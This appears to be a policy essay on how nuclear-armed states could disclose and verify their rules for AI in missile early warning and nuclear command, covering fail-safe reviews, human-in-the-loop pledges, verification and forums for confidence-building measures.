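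**Measured error rates.** Rivals want to know how often the system raises false alarms, because one could start a war by accident, while an attacker would want to know how often it misses a launch, and in what conditions. A more sensitive setting usually produces fewer misses and more false alarms, so an exact rate for one gives clues about the other. The state could privately tell rivals something broad, such as whether any false alarm had reached its political leaders in the past five years, and keep the rest secret. Precise rates might mislead anyway, because engineers have very few real attacks on which to test a warning system. Su and colleagues note a similar shortage of nuclear crises from which to train AI.

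**The model and its training data** should stay secret. They would give a rival's engineers the best evidence of how the system behaves and let an attacker rehearse against it. The data could also reveal how sensitive the sensors are and what the state has learned about other countries' missiles. The declaration can still state that a separate team tests the model and that the military checks the data for tampering, though a rival may not be able to verify these statements.

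### What governments have already published

Existing documents broadly support this sorting. SIPRI suggests the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons as a model. The public directive sets requirements for human judgement and realistic testing, and some weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. It doesn't include test results or software, and it covers weapons rather than missile warning.

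India's short public statement of January 2003 bears more directly on who must act. It set out a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is the only body that can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, supplies information and carries out orders. The government also said it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, but did not describe them. India, whose arsenal is much smaller than Russia's or America's, thus explained who decides without revealing whom else an attacker would need to target.

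The *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, a Pentagon guide to the American nuclear programme, describes the functions of NC3. Drawing on it, Su and colleagues say these include situational awareness, planning, decision-making, and the direction and management of forces. Publishing a list of AI uses under those headings would modestly extend what is already public. The American rule that two independent sensor systems must detect a threat is also public.

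None of these documents offers a precedent for publishing error rates, and American law requires secrecy in a related case. Under a statute reproduced in Justia's *Form of certifications regarding the safety or reliability*, officials must send the president their certifications of confidence in a warhead's safety or reliability "in classified form only". A warhead is not a warning system, but the same fear of revealing a weakness applies to both.

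### Fail-safe reviews

A state could examine its secret details through a fail-safe review and publish only the outline. *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes a review that Congress ordered. An independent advisory committee was to assess the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack-warning systems. Russian and Chinese planners can read that mandate without learning about any flaws in those systems.

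The full findings can go to people with security clearance. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) urged Congress to oversee the review's progress and results, and called for the reviewers to recommend steps the United States could take with other nuclear-armed states. Such oversight lets someone outside the military object if officials ignore a finding. It is harder to arrange in a country without an independent legislature.

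General conclusions can then appear in an unclassified version. Congress has previously required an expert panel on the nuclear stockpile to report in both classified and unclassified form, between 1999 and 2002, according to the copy of the law on CustomsMobile. In November 2014 the Pentagon published a review of its nuclear forces, ordered after a string of scandals. The review found a significant gap between the people who operate the system and their leaders (Dodge, 2014). The United States was therefore willing to admit a serious failing in public, although a management problem is much harder for an enemy to exploit than a blind spot in a radar.

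Calls for new reviews now focus on AI. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams urges every nuclear-armed state to conduct one. Williams argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Su and colleagues also want reviewers to consider technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

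The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* lists questions that a government could use in such a review. The government could safely publish some of its answers, including whether it repeats its reviews and how it acts on earlier findings. It would need to take more care with others, such as how it tests for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. It could also delay publishing a finding until it had fixed the problem. It might then announce that reviewers had found that software could discard a track before any operator saw it, and that operators now see every such track.

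## Would rivals believe the disclosures, and where could they be agreed?

A state can publish its rules for AI in early warning without helping an attacker, but a rival may doubt that the state follows them. Boulanin and colleagues encountered this problem in 2020 when they considered a ban on fully automated nuclear command. Checking such a ban would require inspecting code, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow.

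### Checking what software does

If a government declared that an officer must confirm every missile alert, rivals would have to check its warning software, the settings at each site and the habits of the people on shift. Reading the code might not be enough, because inspectors cannot reliably predict from it how a machine-learning system will behave. They would have to test the system and confirm that the program they tested was the one in service.

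Software can also change quickly. If inspectors count the missiles at a base in May, the number is unlikely to have doubled by June, but a military might remove the confirmation step with a single update and restore it before the next visit. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal requires more transparency when a state could break its promise quickly. Promises about software therefore need closer inspection than promises about silos, although secrecy makes software harder to inspect.

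Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, considers worries about the speed of AI overstated because militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months. This reasoning applies well to the decision to bring AI into a warning network, which takes training and new procedures, but less well to changing a setting in a system that operators already use.

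*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* by Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) includes the idea of zero-knowledge review of algorithms. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a state could prove that a program never forwards an alert without an officer's approval, while keeping the program itself secret. The rival would still have to establish that the military runs this program and has no other route for alerts.

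Hardware may be easier to show to rivals than software. Boulanin and colleagues recommend keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the link between them. Closing a physical gap between the systems takes longer than changing a line of code. But visitors who saw one gap could not rule out a hidden connection elsewhere.

### When a statement carries information

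A rival can learn from a statement that it cannot check, provided that a state with something to hide would be less likely to make it. Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state restrains its use of AI in nuclear command. If restrained and unrestrained states would all publish the same pledge, then after reading it the rival should believe in restraint with probability

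(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%.

The pledge has told the rival nothing. Now suppose the state offers a costlier disclosure, which 90% of restrained states but only 30% of unrestrained ones would accept. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

The increase comes from the ratio of 90 to 30. A disclosure that hurt both kinds of state equally would be uninformative. The result also depends on the rival's initial belief. A rival who began with only a 10% belief in restraint would end at 25%.

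A restrained state with a small arsenal may refuse the disclosure because it would expose a weakness, and such refusals make the disclosure a weaker signal of restraint. If only 50% of restrained states accepted, seeing the disclosure would raise the rival's confidence in the state's restraint from 50% to about 63%, not 75%.

Several real measures might be harder for an unrestrained state to take than for a restrained one. If the law requires human action before a launch, a government that wanted to automate the launch would have to repeal the law in public or break it. Such a law is a weaker check where the leader controls the legislature. If outsiders with security clearance conduct a fail-safe review, a government with an automatic launcher would have to deceive or silence them. A state could also invite foreign officers to watch an exercise in which its operators receive a false alarm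 and reject it. It might stage the exercise, but it would then have to invent and rehearse a procedure it did not use.

Visits of this kind are hard to arrange even for older problems such as nuclear testing. In October 2026 CNN reported that the United States had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites with China, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that proposal, according to *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), an article in the magazine of the American Arms Control Association.

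A pledge that is easy to make can still be useful. It gives legislators, allies and the state's own officers a text to cite, and if a defector later reveals that the government lied, the government may lose credibility on other subjects. If that risk deterred one unrestrained state in five from signing, a rival that had put the chance of restraint at 50% would raise it to about 56% after seeing a state sign. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, acknowledges that agreements on AI would be hard to verify and turns to limits that states impose on themselves. Such limits can prevent a state's own accidents even if no other state believes in them.

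### What human control covers

Even an honest pledge may mislead, because governments use the same words for different arrangements. "Human control", for example, could mean that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, a system cannot proceed until a person approves, as when warning software waits for an officer before alerting the leadership. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when the software sends the alert unless the officer cancels it within 30 seconds.

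States also disagree about how early in the process human control must begin. The Western pledge covers actions that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, such as sorting missile tracks, but the 2024 US–China statement does not.

Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans should keep control but no clear account of which actions humans must oversee. Definitions of NC3 also differ. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, which is narrower than the American definition, so a joint promise about "NC3" could cover different equipment in each country.

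The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant by its terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

Critics say that a bare pledge to keep a human in the loop offers an illusion of safety. An officer with three minutes to respond, who sees only what the software displays and has never known it to fail, may approve whatever it recommends. The state would then have kept its pledge even though the officer added little to the decision. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that managing the risks of AI in nuclear command requires more than a human-in-the-loop rule. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the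 political scientist Sheena Greitens asks Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, whether the commitments are credible or merely tactical, given how hard they are to verify.

Defenders can reply that a pledge at least rules out giving a machine sole authority to launch, and gives negotiators something to build on. Lora Saalman of SIPRI called the 2024 statement an important point of convergence, though she saw both countries integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. In May 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the Trump administration to move the subject to working-level talks, where experts could settle what the promise means in practice. Such talks would answer part of the criticism if the two governments agreed, for example, on who must see a track that a warning system has discarded, which is more definite than a promise of human control.

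### The sentence that left the 2023 declaration

The State Department dropped the Western pledge from its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI before other governments joined. Some states without nuclear weapons had reportedly feared that the pledge would legitimise nuclear use, since a rule for making the decision properly might imply that using the weapons could be proper.

A state can, however, support a rule about who decides to use nuclear weapons without accepting that their use could ever be right. Many non-nuclear states seem to accept this distinction. In 2024, 60 countries endorsed nearly the same wording at the Seoul summit, and Mexico, which has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, drafted resolution 80/23.

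Removing the sentence made the declaration easier for non-nuclear states to join but left it of little use for nuclear disclosure. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration, though it appears to receive little attention.

### A war game and a menu of measures

Wehsener and colleagues wrote their study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, and the State Department sponsored it. They asked AI researchers and policy specialists to play national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds, the players faced decisions about adding AI to nuclear command, responding to an adversary that had done so, merging data streams, relying on software for advice, handling attacks on that software and using it to choose targets.

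The players trusted human advice more than machine advice. Policy specialists distrusted systems they found hard to understand, while AI researchers questioned whether the systems were realistic. Many worried that the adversary would skip testing in its hurry to deploy, but they were willing to leave their own systems running during the crisis, partly to measure how well the systems worked.

Some players also proposed telling the adversary that their own systems were still in research and development. The adversary could not have checked this claim, and a country with a working system would have had the same reason to make it, so by the reasoning above it should have persuaded few people.

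The study groups its proposed CBMs into four kinds. It places each measure on a scale from less effort and international collaboration to more, with examples at both ends:

| Kind of measure | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on military uses of AI | An official says the United States would not build an AI version of Russia's Perimeter | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
| Safety and responsible use | An official promises testing standards for nuclear systems | States agree on standards and allow inspections |
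| Crisis communication | An ambassador messages a counterpart about an incident on WhatsApp | The American, Russian and Chinese presidents share a hotline |
| Education and shared knowledge | An official explains how AI might affect strategic stability | States exchange shared definitions of AI applications and threats |

The scales do not rate effectiveness, and effort is only a rough guide to it. A vague treaty may take years to negotiate, yet an unrestrained state could join it without giving anything up. The testing standards with inspections look more informative, since a state that had skipped its tests would find them harder to accept. Technical participants thought states could agree on standard tests without revealing sensitive methods, but others warned that sharing too much about testing could help an adversary improve its systems.

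The exercise did not test whether any of the measures would reassure a rival, and Wehsener and colleagues regretted the lack of Chinese and Russian perspectives. Their list of measures is useful as a record of what specialists in San Francisco and Washington thought worth trying, but it is poor evidence of what Beijing would believe.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Su and colleagues returned to SIPRI's idea in October 2025. They suggested that states set up hotlines and make national declarations on human control, which the UN Security Council might endorse. They also wanted nuclear-armed states to tell one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising. The Council's endorsement would give the declarations more weight, but any of the P5 could veto it, so they would first have to reach an understanding among themselves.

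The proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) concern what the United States and China might do to each other's systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline and explicit bans on AI attacking those systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

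One advantage of a ban on autonomous cyberattacks over a promise about warning software is that the victim might detect a violation. But the victim would struggle to tell whether a person had ordered the attack or a program had exceeded its instructions, which is why Jiang's hotline matters to the scheme.

Perry World House has begun a project to identify measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept. It suggests that diplomatic interest in AI could help nuclear risk reduction. It also notes that private-sector standards and testing practices are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the Arms Control Association's magazine, calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

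The last two approaches seem more likely than another declaration to change a sceptic's mind. A government that names a public test and explains how its military applies it gives rivals something specific to question, even if it keeps the results secret. But national declarations are much easier to obtain, and would be a reasonable place for Russia to start.

### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so the two countries have no current treaty on those forces to which they could add rules on AI. Boulanin and colleagues had already favoured confidence-building measures as a compromise between treaties, which take years to negotiate, and unilateral measures, which a state can easily reverse.

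The United States and China have the most active talks on AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes their new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, with no means of verification or enforcement. The absence of such means makes them easier to accept. The two governments could use them to name contact points, as SIPRI proposed. This would especially help Chinese diplomats, because Washington divides AI among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, while China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms-control department.

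The channel may be less useful in an emergency. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. An alarm caused by faulty software would leave only minutes to respond. Advance notice of a test, by contrast, doesn't need a quick reply.

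Politics could also interrupt the talks. Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of US arms transfers to Taiwan. Unofficial contacts are less exposed to such disputes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) reported in November that former senior US officials and its own experts had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss fail-safe measures.

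In February 2026 the Chinese ambassador Shen Jian said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join trilateral talks, according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*. But on 19 November, after meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps for doing so, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. If officials do meet, a modest first request would be for a Russian statement on automated launch.

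### The P5, the NPT and the UN

The P5 have held infrequent, informal talks on nuclear policy since 2010. They met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026 to discuss their doctrines and postures, without publicity, and none of the five governments has described the results. The agenda that France, the current chair, announced in April included measures to reduce strategic risks but did not mention AI. Private talks like these are a good way to exchange definitions and rough descriptions of procedures, but they don't inform the public, and they exclude the other four nuclear-armed states.

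Verification could be a serious problem for this group, as an argument about nuclear testing shows. Also in October, the US mission to the UN called the norm against nuclear tests "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", although the test-ban treaty has a worldwide network of sensors to detect tests. A government that finds this insufficient will not easily accept a rival's word about software, though it might accept a voluntary disclosure that imposes no limits.

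The NPT is a less promising forum. Its review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, even after the chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. These conferences normally take place only every five years, and Boulanin and colleagues had already judged that the process was too crowded with other subjects, and that its diplomats had too little technical expertise, for detailed work on AI. States could still use NPT meetings to present national reports. After the conference, its president, Do Hung Viet, urged the P5 to keep talking to one another, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026).

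Boulanin and colleagues thought the General Assembly's First Committee was the only suitable UN disarmament body. It includes all nine nuclear-armed states and can set up groups of governmental experts to study a technical question. Their judgement looks optimistic after the vote on resolution 80/23, a non-binding text that no nuclear-armed state supported. A narrower task might do better, such as having an expert group draft definitions of human control, which would not require any state to disclose a system. Russia and India both complained that states had no agreed concepts, so their response to such an offer would show how much of their objection was about definitions.
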